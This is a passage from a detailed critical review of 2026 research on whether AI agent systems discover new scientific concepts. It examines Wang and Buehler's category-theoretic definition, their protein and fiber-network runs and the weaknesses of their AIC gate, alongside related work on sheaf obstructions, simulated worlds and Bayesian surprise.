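The paper describes the vocabulary in two ways, which lead to opposite answers. When Wang and Buehler introduce the run, they list what they call "the relevant fixed schema". It has types for protein chains, contact graphs, compliance and slow-mode quantities, as well as a general type for feature terms and another for complete formulas. In this schema, mode-conditioned compliance is a feature term and the final law is a formula. Both types were there from the start, so by this description the run was search.

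In the audit, every accepted feature has its own type. Mode-conditioned compliance is then a new type, and the same run contains a discovery.

For example, suppose a program has ten transformed quantities, and a feature may be either one of them or the product of two different ones, which gives 10 + 45 = 55 possible features. Someone who lists all 55 as types before the run will record only search, whichever formula wins, but someone who lists only the accepted features after the run will record a new type whenever the program accepts a feature it hadn't used before.

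Wang and Buehler waited until the end, and they also chose how often to compare schemas. The gate accepted 16 changes in the last iteration alone. If they had drawn a schema after each one, they would have seen several smaller transitions, including some for features that the Builder removed before the iteration ended.

Comparing iterations less often also changes the result. Because transitions compose, the whole run can count as a single transition from iteration 0 to iteration 3. That comparison misses the boundary product, which appeared and was dropped in between, so the product in the final law looks like the system's first.

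Dropped features cause another difficulty. The definition requires a map that sends every type in the old schema to a type in the new one. The audit's schemas contain only what the accepted formula uses, so when iteration 2 dropped the chain-end features from the formula, their types had no counterpart in the new schema. The audit therefore transports only the types that both schemas share, which is less than the definition requires.

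Wang and Buehler could easily fix this by keeping the retired types in the schema and marking them as no longer in use, since they already record dropped features as superseded rather than deleted. But the boundary product would then still be in the vocabulary at iteration 2, so the transition to the final law would start from a schema that already contained a product.

*Ingest* (2026), an entry in a personal knowledge base, raises the same general objection. It asks whether a transition that passes the gate is real discovery or "sophisticated search within a meta-schema", and argues that the paper asserts an answer without settling the question. The entry was based on a condensed summary of the paper, but the details of the audit strengthen the objection.

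### The case for the definition

The best defense of Wang and Buehler is that a scientific vocabulary consists only of the terms investigators have committed to using, which are far fewer than their notation can express. Anyone who knew algebra could write mass times velocity squared before Leibniz argued that this was the right measure of a moving body's force. If finding a formula were mere search whenever existing notation could express it, hardly any formula in physics would count as a discovery.

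Wang and Buehler use this language when they call the product a new "scientific commitment". On this view, the boundary product doesn't matter much. The system had multiplied before, but had never used a residue's part in the collective motion to adjust the effect of its softness.

This defense is reasonable, but it changes the definition. The formal definition concerns the types and operations a regime allows, not the commitments the system has accepted. Singh, who supports the paper, also says the test is whether the space of admissible artifacts changed. If products were admissible from the start, that space didn't change when the gate accepted this one.

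A definition based on commitments would also need a rule for which accepted formulas create a new term and which are just better formulas. The MDL gate can't provide this rule because it scores an adjusted threshold and a new kind of feature the same way, by total bits.

A stronger, more modest defense is that readers can inspect a declared schema. Anyone can see the boundary product in the audit's table and ask why a later product counts as new. Critics would have much less to examine in a press release announcing that an AI had found a new concept.

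### Did category theory do any work?

*Ingest* also argues that the mathematics may be "naming structure rather than explaining it". The protein result depends on the MDL gate, a standard way of choosing between models that "needs no category theory to apply".

This is correct for the selection of the formula. The gate compared description lengths without using category theory. Without the audit, the system would have ended with the same formula and constants. Every figure in bits in the audit's table comes from the MDL scores.

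Wang and Buehler can reply that the categorical part is there to record what happened. Somebody who saw only the final law might credit the system with discovering that slow modes matter for flexibility. The audit shows that it didn't, because the slowest mode was in the vocabulary from the start. The audit also shows which features the system added and later dropped, and that the protein data stayed on file when the formula changed.

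That information is useful, but a simple log of the features added and removed in each iteration, with the data behind them, would have supported nearly all the same conclusions. Sorting the new types meant following arrows through a small graph, and counting the new residues took one subtraction. *Ingest* notes that the paper has no comparison with a plain typed knowledge graph, which would be needed to show that the extra mathematics helps.

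The mathematics could help more in situations that this run didn't test, such as when a system splits one type into two, merges records from different laboratories, or has two routes that should give the same result. The rules for functors and natural transformations define exactly what must stay the same in those cases, and a violation could easily go unnoticed in an informal log.

It would also help if software applied the rules while the agents were working, which Wang and Buehler list as an open problem. They want tools that can replay a chain of results after an update, check that the old and new records still agree, and record withdrawn models without deleting their history.

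*Ingest* recommends judging the gate and the preservation of evidence separately from what it calls the "categorical dressing", which is a sensible way to read the protein experiment. Whether or not the last revision counts as discovery, the run is a documented example of agents revising a formula under a strict rule, with the rejected and withdrawn versions on record.

### "Without intervention"

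Buehler claimed in his announcement that the system perceives the shift to a new vocabulary without intervention. The agents did have a good deal of independence in revising the formula.

Noticing a change of vocabulary is a separate task, and the evidence doesn't show the agents doing it. The audit, which Wang and Buehler describe as "post-hoc", started from the formulas the system had already accepted, so its result could not affect what the agents did. The paper's contribution statement credits Buehler with developing Builder/Breaker and doing the associated analysis.

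At least one name in the audit's schema also differs from the name used in the run. The run's label for participation was "mode1_abs_z", but the audit has a type called "NormModeAmpl". The renaming is harmless, but it is another sign that the audit's vocabulary describes the run after the fact and that the agents weren't consulting it as they worked.

In Wang and Buehler's general account, a discovery system updates its regime when the current schema cannot represent the evidence. It then has to extend the schema, grammar, gate or set of tools. They write that difficult proteins forced such an extension in Builder/Breaker, but they report no point at which an agent concluded that the existing grammar was inadequate and proposed a new operation for it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the agents revised a formula using quantities and a scoring rule that people had given them.

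### "Objective"

Buehler also announced that novelty becomes objective, and the paper's abstract includes a similar claim that retrieval, search and discovery can be separated "without subjective novelty". The audit can separate them this way only after someone has fixed the schemas.

Whether the protein experiment meets the definition depends on the choice of schemas, and the definition gives no way to choose between the paper's "relevant fixed schema" and the schemas in the audit.

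The timing makes this problem worse, because Wang and Buehler already knew which formula had won and had an interest in the answer. They could remove much of the doubt by publishing the Builder's types and permitted operations before a new run and logging every later change, so that the vocabulary used to judge the run could not have been fitted to its result.

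## CategoryScienceClaw and the fiber-network run

Wang and Buehler had to reconstruct the vocabulary of the protein run afterward, from the formulas the system had accepted. Their second system, CategoryScienceClaw, records types, operations and decisions as artifacts during an investigation. It is a wrapper around ScienceClaw, the laboratory's platform for teams of research agents. Wang designed and built the wrapper and ran its case studies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the underlying language model.

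In the main case study, the system had to determine whether the number of fibers or their directions better explained how a fiber network responds to stretching.

### What the layer adds to ScienceClaw

CategoryScienceClaw describes each ScienceClaw skill (a tool that agents can run) by a signature, which lists the types it takes and the type it returns, so the skill becomes an arrow in a schema. A skill that fits a straight line might have this signature:

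$$\text{StressStrainTable} \xrightarrow{\ \text{linear fit}\ } \text{LinearModel}$$

ScienceClaw matches data to skills loosely, by field name, and signatures could fix this. If DNA and protein sequences are separate types, a skill that accepts only one can't receive the other by mistake.

Every artifact still carries a list of its parents and a hash, which is a digital fingerprint of its contents. In ScienceClaw, Wang and colleagues computed the hash with the standard SHA-256 function. Changing one digit of a stored stiffness produces a completely different hash, so anyone can detect the edit. The hash can't show whether the number was correct when the system stored it.

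An open need is an agent's request for missing data. The layer treats each one as a typed hole, a gap in the provenance diagram that only an artifact of the stated type can fill. If an agent needs a stress–strain table, either a simulation or a literature search could fill the hole, as long as it returns one.

Wang and Buehler call the layer "proof-carrying". The term comes from computer security, where a program can come with a proof that the receiving machine checks before running it. In CategoryScienceClaw, certificates cover types and provenance. A certificate could establish that a fitted line came from a particular table through a skill that accepts such tables, but not that a straight line is a good model of the material.

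The histories have been short so far. Wang and colleagues report that the average chain of parents was 2.00 to 2.25 steps deep in the four ScienceClaw investigations from March 2026. A person can check a chain of that length by hand, so certificates would be more useful in longer investigations.

When a model fails its gate, the system marks it as rejected and keeps it with the score that decided the comparison. It can also mark artifacts as active, superseded or pruned. Published papers often leave out the models that lost, so readers can't easily judge whether the winner was compared with strong alternatives. In the fiber-network run, the rejected model is the most informative item in the record.

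The gate uses pressure scores, feedback on the agents' forum and reputation, as well as the scientific comparison, to determine which artifacts stay active. A popular result can therefore attract more work, even though popularity doesn't affect its statistical score.

### What the software doesn't do

The ArtifactReactor currently matches open needs to skills using pressure scores and overlapping field names. Wang and Buehler say that it "does not yet solve a formal Kan-extension or lifting problem", and they call its current method the engineering analogue. They also say that the map from artifacts to forum posts has the shape of a functor, but that the software doesn't certify it as one.

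The paper is less clear about whether skills have signatures yet. In the section on the layer, Wang and Buehler present them as already in place, but in the conclusion they describe declared inputs, outputs and constraints as part of "the next step". The software may record signatures without enforcing them, which would reconcile the two accounts. Elsewhere, Wang and Buehler say a full implementation would need *checked* signatures and explicit maps from each state of the record to the next.

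An outside catalogue makes a stronger claim than Wang and Buehler do. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *CategoryScienceClaw*, the layer allows regime transitions to be "machine-verified". The system writes a regime-transition record for each run, but verifying a transition would mean checking its schema map and its preservation map, and the paper doesn't describe software that checks either.

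### A schema without arrows

Wang and Buehler are careful about how much of a schema the code contains. If $A_t$ is the set of artifacts on file at time $t$ and $\tau(a)$ is the type of artifact $a$, they say the software provides at minimum:

$$I_t(X) = \{\,a \in A_t : \tau(a) = X\,\}$$

This groups the artifacts by type. The schema is a list of types with only an identity arrow on each. It is still a category, but most of the paper's mathematics has nothing to apply to.

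The left Kan extension fills a new type by following arrows from old types. In a schema without arrows between types, it can only copy each old box:

$$(\mathrm{Lan}_u I_t)(A') = \begin{cases} I_t(A) & \text{if } A' \text{ is the old type } A \\ \varnothing & \text{if } A' \text{ is new} \end{cases}$$

Everything stored under a new type is therefore residual, regardless of its content. Suppose a system has stored a stiffness of 119.4 kilopascals (kPa) and then stores the same value as 0.1194 megapascals under a new type called StiffnessMPa. The second entry is residual, and the Kan obstruction would certify that transport could not have supplied it. In the full theory, an arrow that converts units would prevent this.

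The safeguard against rewriting history also disappears. It requires updates to agree with the schema's operations, and without an arrow from structures to contact graphs, there is no operation to check. Distinct artifacts must still remain distinct, but someone could attach the wrong graph to a protein without violating any equation.

CategoryScienceClaw records operations in the parent lists. Wang and Buehler use these lists to build a second structure, a graph that links each artifact to its parents by the skill that produced it. The graph shows which operations took place, but not which ones are allowed, as a schema would. A researcher could derive a schema from the graph by adding an arrow between two types whenever a skill has turned one into the other. But that schema would depend on the same run that was to be checked against it, a problem the protein audit also had.

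### From twelve fibers to a report

The run started with a representative network of 12 fibers and a table of stress and strain. Strain is how far a material stretches relative to its original length, and stress is the force per unit area needed to stretch it. Wang and Buehler describe the inputs as deterministic and computational, so the table came from a calculation rather than a testing machine.

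The system first summarized the fibers' directions. Each fiber lies at an angle $\theta$ and has a weight. The paper doesn't define the weights, though fiber length would be a natural choice. The system represents each fiber by an arrow of length one, with components $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and takes weighted averages of the products of these components:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \langle\cos^2\theta\rangle & \langle\cos\theta\,\sin\theta\rangle \\ \langle\cos\theta\,\sin\theta\rangle & \langle\sin^2\theta\rangle \end{pmatrix}$$

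The angle brackets stand for averages over the fibers. The resulting table, $A$, is the orientation tensor. Its main axis is the direction in which the fibers mostly point. The strength of the alignment is the order parameter:

$$S = \sqrt{\langle\cos 2\theta\rangle^2 + \langle\sin 2\theta\rangle^2}$$

The formula doubles the angles because a fiber has no front or back, so 10° and 190° must count as the same orientation. $S$ is 1 if all the fibers are parallel and 0 if their angles are spread evenly. Two fibers at right angles also give 0, while two fibers at 30° and 60° give 0.87, with a main axis at 45°.

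For the 12 fibers, the system found $S = 0.673$ and a main axis at 47.9°. That is about as well aligned as six fibers tilted 24° to one side of an axis and six tilted 24° to the other. If all the fibers have equal weight, a standard test shows that 12 fibers placed at random would have an $S$ this high about three times in a thousand.

The system then fitted a straight line to the table:

$$\sigma = E\epsilon + \sigma_0$$

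Here $\sigma$ is the stress, $\epsilon$ is the strain, and the slope $E$ is the stiffness. The fitted stiffness was 119.4 kPa, so each extra percentage point of strain adds about 1.2 kPa of stress. The fit had an R² of 0.999989, so the typical deviation from the line is about a third of a percent of the typical variation in stress.

The gate compared two candidate models. $M_0$, the "isotropic fiber-count descriptor", represents the network by its number of fibers and treats it as behaving the same in every direction. $M_1$, the "orientation-tensor anisotropic stiffness surrogate", combines the orientation tensor with the fitted stiffness. The rule was to accept $M_1$ if it had the lower Akaike information criterion (AIC) and passed the diagnostics. Its AIC was lower by 123.87, so the system accepted $M_1$ and kept $M_0$ as a rejected alternative. The system also added a perturbation test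 and produced a figure and report. Wang and Buehler conclude that orientation and stiffness together explain the network's response better than the fiber count does.

### How much of the result is residual?

Wang and Buehler call the run "a typed discovery move". They say the old regime could hold files, counts and stress–strain data, and the new one adds five kinds of artifact, all of which they list as residual.

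That is what a schema without arrows would give. However, the paper also contains a diagram of the run with arrows in it, one of which leads from the network to the orientation tensor. If those arrows belong to the new schema, the old records already supply a formal entry for the tensor, and calculating it only fills in the value. The other artifacts change status too:

| Artifact | Schema without arrows | Schema with the diagram's arrows |
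|---|---|---|
| Orientation tensor | Residual | Transported, from the network |
| Main axis | Residual | Transported, if an arrow leads to it from the tensor |
| Anisotropic stiffness model | Residual | Transported, from the network and the stress–strain table |
| Gate record | Residual | Transported, from the models, tensor and fit |
| Perturbation test | Residual | Residual, because no arrow leads to it |

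Even the last entry is doubtful, because a perturbation test is usually another calculation on the same inputs. Adding one more arrow would leave no residual artifacts.

The formula for the tensor is a textbook one. The paper says the calculations used ScienceClaw skills and deterministic local analyses, and it doesn't credit the agents with inventing any of them. The run could still have qualified as a discovery if the agents had devised a way of calculating the tensor, since a new operation can itself count as residual.

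### What did the AIC gate compare?

A more basic problem with the evidence for $M_1$ is that it all comes from one network. The fiber count (12) and the orientation tensor are the same in every row of the stress–strain table, so the table can't show which of them explains the stiffness.

The formula for the line contains strain, a slope and an intercept, but no angles. Replacing the 12 fibers with 12 evenly spread ones, without changing the table, would reduce the order parameter to 0 but leave the stiffness and the line's R² and AIC unchanged.

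The fiber count is always 12, so a model that uses only the count has to predict the same stress in every row, and its best prediction is the average stress. If that is how $M_0$ worked, the difference of 123.87 came from comparing a sloping line with a flat one at the gate.

The published figures allow a check. For models with bell-curve errors, the difference in AIC depends on the number of rows $n$, the R² of the line and the number of extra parameters. A sloping line has one more parameter than a flat one, so the difference should be:

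$$\Delta\mathrm{AIC} = n \ln\frac{1}{1-R^2} - 2$$

The paper's text doesn't give $n$. Since the R² is rounded to six decimal places, each possible $n$ gives a narrow range:

| Rows in the table | Expected AIC difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 111.7 to 112.6 |
| 11 | 123.1 to 124.1 |
| 12 | 134.5 to 135.6 |

The reported value fits 11 rows, the number in a table that runs from zero strain to a maximum in ten equal steps. This inference uses only published numbers and doesn't prove how the code works. The ranges cover about 9 percent of the scale, so an unrelated number would have about that chance of landing in one of them. But another of the laboratory's runs supports the same reading. It also compared a straight line with a rejected alternative, which Wang and Buehler call a "mean-force null model", meaning a flat line. The code for all these runs is in the categoryscienceclaw-mechanics branch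 of the ScienceClaw repository, and checking the number of rows and the formula for $M_0$ there would settle the question.

If this reading is right, the gate showed that stress rises when the network stretches, which is true of nearly any solid, including isotropic ones such as rubber. A fair version of $M_0$ would also include strain, for instance by making stress proportional to strain with a stiffness that depends on the number of fibers. With a single network, that model could use the same slope and intercept as $M_1$ and fit exactly as well, so AIC would favor whichever model had fewer parameters.

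The size of the difference is not reassuring either, because each additional row on the same line adds about 11.4 to it. A table of 101 rows from the same network would give a difference of about 1,150 but no more information about fiber direction.

The accepted model's name describes the material as anisotropic, meaning that its stiffness varies with direction, but the run reports only one stiffness. The paper's text doesn't specify the direction of stretching relative to the network's main axis at 47.9°, what the perturbation test changed, or what the test found. Slightly changing the stresses would test the line, and changing the angles would test the tensor, but neither would connect the line to the tensor.

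The typed record didn't prevent this error, and a certificate wouldn't have caught it, because the gate's inputs were all recorded and of the right types. A parent list shows which artifacts were available to an operation, not whether its result depended on them. In ScienceClaw's basic pipeline, as Wang and colleagues describe it, each new artifact lists the previous step's output as its parent. A useful additional check would be to change one parent at a time and rerun the gate. Here the AIC difference would have stayed at 123.87 however the tensor was changed, which would have exposed the problem.

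The problem is easier to find because the system kept the rejected model, the acceptance rule and the score, which let a reader work out what the comparison probably was. A report with only the accepted model and its R² would have looked more convincing.

### What data could separate the two models?

Fiber direction almost certainly affects stiffness. A simple model illustrates why, and what to look for in a proper test. Suppose a sheet contains 12 identical fibers that stretch with it, and someone pulls the sheet in one direction while holding its width fixed. A fiber at an angle $\varphi$ to the pull contributes to the stiffness in proportion to $\cos^4\varphi$. One factor of $\cos^2\varphi$ arises because a tilted fiber stretches less, and the other because less of its tension acts along the pull.

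The table gives the stiffness of three such sheets, as a fraction of what it would be if every fiber pointed along the pull:

| Directions of the 12 fibers | Order parameter | Stiffness along the main axis | Stiffness across it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 10 along the axis, 2 across it | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 6 tilted 24° one way, 6 tilted 24° the other | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 25 |

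All three have the same number of fibers, so the count can't account for the differences. The last two have almost the same orientation tensor, yet one is five times as stiff along the axis as across it and the other is 25 times as stiff. In this model, the tensor is too coarse to predict stiffness in every direction. Testing only the fiber count and the tensor as candidate explanations would not reveal this.

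The most direct test would use many networks with 12 fibers each and different degrees of alignment, all stretched in the same direction relative to their main axis. The fiber-count model predicts the same stiffness for all of them, apart from random variation. A second group could keep the alignment fixed and vary the fiber count. Each network should supply one data point, its stiffness, however many rows its stress–strain table has. With 20 networks in the first group, a model with one extra parameter for alignment would have a lower AIC than the fiber-count model if alignment explained more than about 10 percent of the variation in stiffness. The original inputs were computational, so generating 20 more networks shouldn't be difficult.

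Even a single network could provide some evidence if the researchers stretched it in two directions. *Stiffness anisotropy coordinates supracellular contractility driving long-range myotube-ECM alignment*, a study of how young muscle fibers line up on a surface, includes such a test. It reports the stiffness of liquid-crystal networks along the direction of molecular alignment and at right angles to it, taken from the initial straight part of the stress–strain curves. On an isotropic comparison network with the same chemical formulation, the muscle fibers lined up only in small patches with no preferred direction, so the difference in alignment can't be due to chemistry.

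Real networks may need a more detailed description than either model provides. Fibers can bend as well as stretch, and they don't all share the load equally. *Towards Understanding Structure-Function Relationships in Random Fiber Networks* (2025) relates a network's overall response to its force chains, the connected paths of fibers that carry much of the load. Two networks with the same fiber count and orientation tensor could have quite different force chains, so a good set of candidates would include a model based on how the fibers connect.

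### The three supplementary runs

Wang and Buehler report three more CategoryScienceClaw runs in a supplement, all with the same pattern of an accepted model, a rejected one and a gate. One uses a molecular structure with the database code 7T10, another uses 12 paths along which a cell might transmit force to its surroundings, and the last uses a curved membrane.

| Run | Accepted model | Rejected model | Reported results |
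|---|---|---|---|
| 7T10 | Force rises in a straight line with extension | Average force | Stiffness 253.1 piconewtons per nanometer; peak force 767.0 piconewtons at 2.4 nanometers; R² 0.943 |
| Force paths | Adhesion, coupling to the cell's skeleton, displacement and path length | Adhesion only | Highest traction 72.9 pascals, on path 12; R² 0.40 for adhesion only |
| Membrane | Bending energy | Curvature only | Typical (root-mean-square) curvature 0.155 per micrometer; average energy 0.239 $k_BT$ per square micrometer |

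According to the methods section, the records support reproducible reasoning "without turning the example cases into empirical validation claims". This caveat also applies to the fiber network, and it is more cautious than the main text's statement that the result "supports anisotropic mechanics".

The 7T10 run has the same weakness as the fiber-network run. The system identified six positions where contacts are concentrated and presented the straight line as "anchored" by them. But the reported gate compares a line with an average, so it tests whether force increases with extension, not whether those contacts are responsible. Wang and Buehler say the result supports contact-localized mechanics only for this computational stand-in and isn't a measured stiffness.

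In the membrane run, the accepted model appears to be the rejected one multiplied by a constant. The reported average energy is ten times the square of the reported curvature, to within rounding:

$$10 \times 0.15471241^2 = 0.2393593$$

The usual formula for bending energy is half the bending modulus times the curvature squared, so the factor of ten corresponds to a modulus of 20 $k_BT$, where $k_BT$ is the typical energy of thermal motion. The total energy of 11.73 $k_BT$ is 49 times the average, as it would be for a seven-by-seven grid of squares, each one square micrometer in area. Calculating an energy from a shape is physically meaningful, because energies determine which shapes a membrane tends to take. But the conversion here relied on a single constant, and the supplement lists material properties among the run's inputs. The gate compared two descriptions of the same shape and didn't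 test either against a measurement.

The force-path run has the best design of the four because adhesion and the other quantities can differ from one path to the next, so the data could favor one model over the other. The supplement's summary doesn't give an R² for the full model. With only 12 paths, adding three useless quantities to adhesion would be expected to raise R² from 0.40 to about 0.58 by chance. The full model would need an R² above about 0.64 to be preferred under the AIC rule from the fiber-network run.

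## Other 2026 attempts to tell whether an AI can form new concepts

Neither MIT system had to detect that its vocabulary had become inadequate. Wang and Buehler compared the protein run's vocabularies after it ended, and the fiber-network run used textbook quantities. Between May and October 2026, several other groups worked on how an AI might detect that its vocabulary is inadequate, or how to judge the ideas it produces.

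### A score for theories that stop fitting together

In *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, posted in May 2026, Olivieri and Hernández ask when an old theory needs only a correction and when it needs a new idea. A sheaf is a mathematical structure for combining local descriptions. If the descriptions agree wherever their regions overlap, they "glue" into a single description of the whole.

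Their running example is the addition of velocities. If someone walks at speed $u$ along a train moving at speed $v$, everyday physics gives a speed over the ground of $u + v$. Special relativity gives:

$$w = \frac{u+v}{1+uv/c^2}$$

The two formulas give practically the same result at walking pace but differ close to the speed of light, $c$. Two speeds of $0.5c$, for example, combine to $0.8c$, not $c$.

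Olivieri and Hernández fit each candidate formula once to low-speed data and once to high-speed data, then compare the two fitted versions at intermediate speeds. If the versions disagree there, the formula has matched each set of data only by becoming a different theory in each. This disagreement, $G$, is one part of a score they call the obstruction:

$$\text{Obs} = R_s + R_o + 1.5R_t + 1.5G + 2C + 1.5P + 0.25K$$

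The three $R$ terms are the errors of a single overall fit at low, intermediate and high speeds. $C$ penalizes broken constraints, such as a speed faster than light, and $P$ penalizes a formula that fails to reproduce the old theory where it worked. $K$ penalizes changes to the theory, with a larger penalty for a new idea than for a correction. The method selects the candidate with the lowest score.

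In one case, simple addition scores 3.870, a polynomial correction 0.771 and the relativistic formula 0.401. The penalty for a new idea is usually 1.5 to 1.7, which adds about 0.4 to the score, so it accounts for almost all of the relativistic formula's score. If the weight on $K$ had been two to three times higher, the polynomial would have scored best. Olivieri and Hernández also found that their results were more sensitive to this weight than to any other.

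Wang and Buehler use the terms "transport" and "obstruction" differently from Olivieri and Hernández. They transport old records into a new vocabulary, whereas Olivieri and Hernández transport an old theory to new conditions. Wang and Buehler's obstruction is a yes-or-no property of a schema, present when no arrow leads from the old types to a new one. Anyone can check this without a measurement, but only after somebody has added the new type. The sheaf obstruction is a number calculated from data, and it can be high before the vocabulary changes, so it can give a system a reason to look for new terms.

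The velocity example shows how the two differ. If a schema has a general type for formulas, the relativistic law for adding velocities is just another formula, so it meets no obstruction of the MIT kind, however badly simple addition fails.

Olivieri and Hernández tested their score on 30 cases, five from each of six textbook changes in physics. Three of the changes need a new idea, such as the step from classical to quantum formulas for thermal radiation. The other three need only a correction, such as allowing for large swings of a pendulum. Each case has three to five candidates, so random guessing would pick the intended one in about 8 of the 30 cases.

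| Score used to rank the candidates | Intended candidate chosen | Right kind of change chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Full obstruction | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Error on the new conditions only | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All errors plus gluing | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Full obstruction without gluing | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Choosing candidates by their error on the new conditions alone finds the intended one as often as using the full score does. The full score is better only at telling corrections from new ideas, where it gets three more cases right. Without gluing, the part that comes from sheaf theory, the score picks two more of the intended candidates but gets the kind of change wrong once. Olivieri and Hernández trace this to noisy data on gases, where a simpler correction than the intended one can look more coherent.

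People supplied all the candidates, so the experiment shows that a score can choose between a known right answer and known wrong ones. Olivieri and Hernández leave inventing candidates to future work. People also labeled each candidate as a correction or a new idea (an extension). These labels are debatable, because the definitions allow a correction to modify the form of a law but also count a new form of law as an extension.

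Olivieri and Hernández's method would still have improved the protein experiment. The Builder refitted its formula to all the residues together, which can hide a conflict between groups of proteins. Fitting compact and hinged proteins separately, then comparing the two versions on proteins in between, would have shown whether a single formula could cover both. Olivieri and Hernández also kept a fourth set of data out of the score, a check the protein run lacked. The intended candidates had an average error of 0.037 on that set, against 0.252 for the best wrong ones.

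### Invented worlds

A language model may seem to discover a rule that was already in its training data. The Gaussian network model and its slow modes have been in the scientific literature for decades, so GPT-5.5 had very probably been trained on text about them before the protein run.

ARIA, the British research funder, tried to rule out this possibility in a trial it described in June. Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built an AI scientist called Albert and placed it in five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, whose hidden laws differ from Earth's. Albert divides the work among agents. An Explorer makes the first observations, a Theorist proposes cautious or risky hypotheses, and a Technician operates the simulated instruments. A Director manages the process, and a Chronicler summarizes the others' findings.

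Rowstron and Chadha ran Albert with different frontier models and found a sharp rise in ability over the previous six months, although results varied by model and by world. In a separate test, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible alloy and decide when to stop, with each experiment carrying a cost. The researchers compared four designs, from plain tool calls to a version that could write its own optimization code and consult a long-term memory of strategies. The extra software brought almost no automatic benefit. ARIA's announcement gives no scores for either test, so the size of these effects is unclear.

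The alloy result is relevant to CategoryScienceClaw, which is also software wrapped around a language model. Typed records may make the work easier to audit, but Wang and Buehler haven't compared the agents' results with and without them, and Albert's experience is a reason not to assume that the records improve those results.

Invented worlds test whether a model can infer an unfamiliar rule, which isn't quite the same as forming a new concept. If gravity in one of the worlds weakened with the cube of distance, Albert could discover that by changing an exponent, which would be search under the MIT definition. To test for a new vocabulary, the designers would need a law that depends on a quantity that no instrument measures and Albert has no term for at the start.

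### Surprise that changes with experience

AutoDiscovery proposes hypotheses, checks them against data, and uses "Bayesian surprise" to decide what to investigate next. Bayesian surprise is how far a language model's belief in a hypothesis shifts when the model receives the evidence.

In June, researchers revised this measure because AutoDiscovery always started from the model's original beliefs. Suppose the model gives a 20 percent chance that a drug works in mice, and the data raise this to 90 percent. If the system then tests the drug in rats, the original method may again start near 20 percent and record a second large surprise, even though someone who remembered the mouse result would expect the drug to work in rats.

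The revised system updates its beliefs from earlier findings before it tests a new hypothesis. Of the methods the researchers compared, retrieving relevant past discoveries best predicted what the model would believe after seeing the new evidence. By this standard, 37.5 percent of the original surprises were spurious. The researchers then changed the search to avoid spurious surprises and favor more varied hypotheses. Total surprise, measured from the updated beliefs, rose by an average of 30.62 percent across five fields. Part of that gain is expected because the new search is designed to increase the same quantity the researchers used to compare it with the old one.

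A surprising result may need no new vocabulary. If a familiar material turned out to be ten times stiffer than expected, the existing type for stiffness could still record the value. Buehler offered the vocabulary test as an objective alternative to judgments of surprise, but it has a similar problem with its baseline. The protein audit compared each vocabulary only with the previous one, which no longer included the earlier boundary product.

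### How deep is the change?

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, are concerned with the depth of a discovery. They divide discoveries in physics into three overlapping categories:

| Category | What is new | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution, prediction or device | The transistor | Predicting how proteins fold |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
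| C | A principle or mathematical framework | Calculus | None |

They wrote in July that no AI had made a discovery in category C. They don't blame a lack of creativity, since an OpenAI model had disproved a famous geometric conjecture by Paul Erdős. They think the hard part is judging which of many new ideas are worth years of work. Leading physicists seldom write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes language models toward a field's consensus, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong by the standards of that consensus.

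The protein law would belong in category B because it is an explicit formula fitted to data. Wang and Buehler's definition of discovery doesn't measure depth, so a run can meet it without coming close to a new framework.

The two papers also differ on where new ideas come from. Builder/Breaker revises its formula in response to failed predictions. According to Shalyt and colleagues, Einstein arrived at general relativity by starting with principles of symmetry rather than data on Mercury's orbit. He found a theory that satisfied those principles and only then looked for evidence. A gate that accepts a change only if it shortens the description of existing data would do little to reward such a theory for its principles, and would give a system no reason to pursue them while the theory was incomplete.

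Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing whether AI can repeat past scientific discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. If models pass such tests and succeed in artificial worlds but still produce no comparable theory of the real world, Shalyt and colleagues would see this as a sign that the obstacle may lie partly in physics.

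### What a new concept costs

*A General Theory of Scientific Discovery for AI* (2026), posted in August, starts further back than the MIT paper. Its agent has no list of objects or variables, only a history of observations and the conditions under which it made them. A theory is any program that predicts future observations, and the best theory minimizes:

$$J(T) = N\,L(T) + (\ln 2)\,D(T \mid B)$$

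$L(T)$ is the average prediction loss on data held out from fitting, and $N$ is the number of future predictions that matter. $D(T \mid B)$ is the program's length in bits for somebody who already has $B$, a library of accepted science. The factor $\ln 2$ converts bits into nats, the unit of the prediction loss.

As in Cao and Yang's accounting, a new concept has to save more nats in prediction than it takes to encode. A 20-bit concept takes 13.9 nats, so it must save at least 0.139 nats per prediction over 100 predictions, but only 0.0014 over 10,000. The number of predictions, $N$, therefore determines how large a concept the agent can justify adding. The theory requires people to fix $N$ and the mix of prediction tasks before comparing candidates, and to set a margin for chance.

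Unlike the MIT protein gate, this rule would require the protein law to outperform its rival on proteins not used to fit either one.

The rule is also less sensitive to the choice of starting vocabulary. A formula that multiplies two known quantities has a shorter description if the library already contains multiplication. Under the MIT definition, including multiplication can turn a discovery into mere search, whereas here it changes only the length of the description. That length still depends on what somebody put in the library, and the system can choose only among the programs available to it. The theory is so far a proposal without experiments.

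*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) examines how discovery systems choose experiments. Many choose the experiment on which their candidate theories disagree most. If every candidate model of a pendulum ignores air resistance, the models may converge on the same predictions as data accumulate, leaving the system with nothing to test even though all of them are wrong.

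Ma and colleagues have the system propose a change to the structure of its theories, along with an experiment that tests whether the change is necessary. They report that the gains carry over to ODEBench and ODEBase, two collections of differential-equation models, and to the simulated worlds of DiscoverPhysics.

This kind of test would suit the MIT protein law. Among stiff residues, the law predicts *less* flexibility for those that move more in the slowest mode, while a formula that added a positive term for that motion would predict more. Testing proteins with many such residues would show whether the product is needed, which a pooled score over all residues can't do.

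### The Unique Games proof

Wang and Buehler start from the premise that existing AI scientists mostly recombine, optimize and reformulate within a fixed vocabulary. The empty AI box in category C is consistent with this, but an AI proof published in October is evidence that AI can also introduce new constructions.

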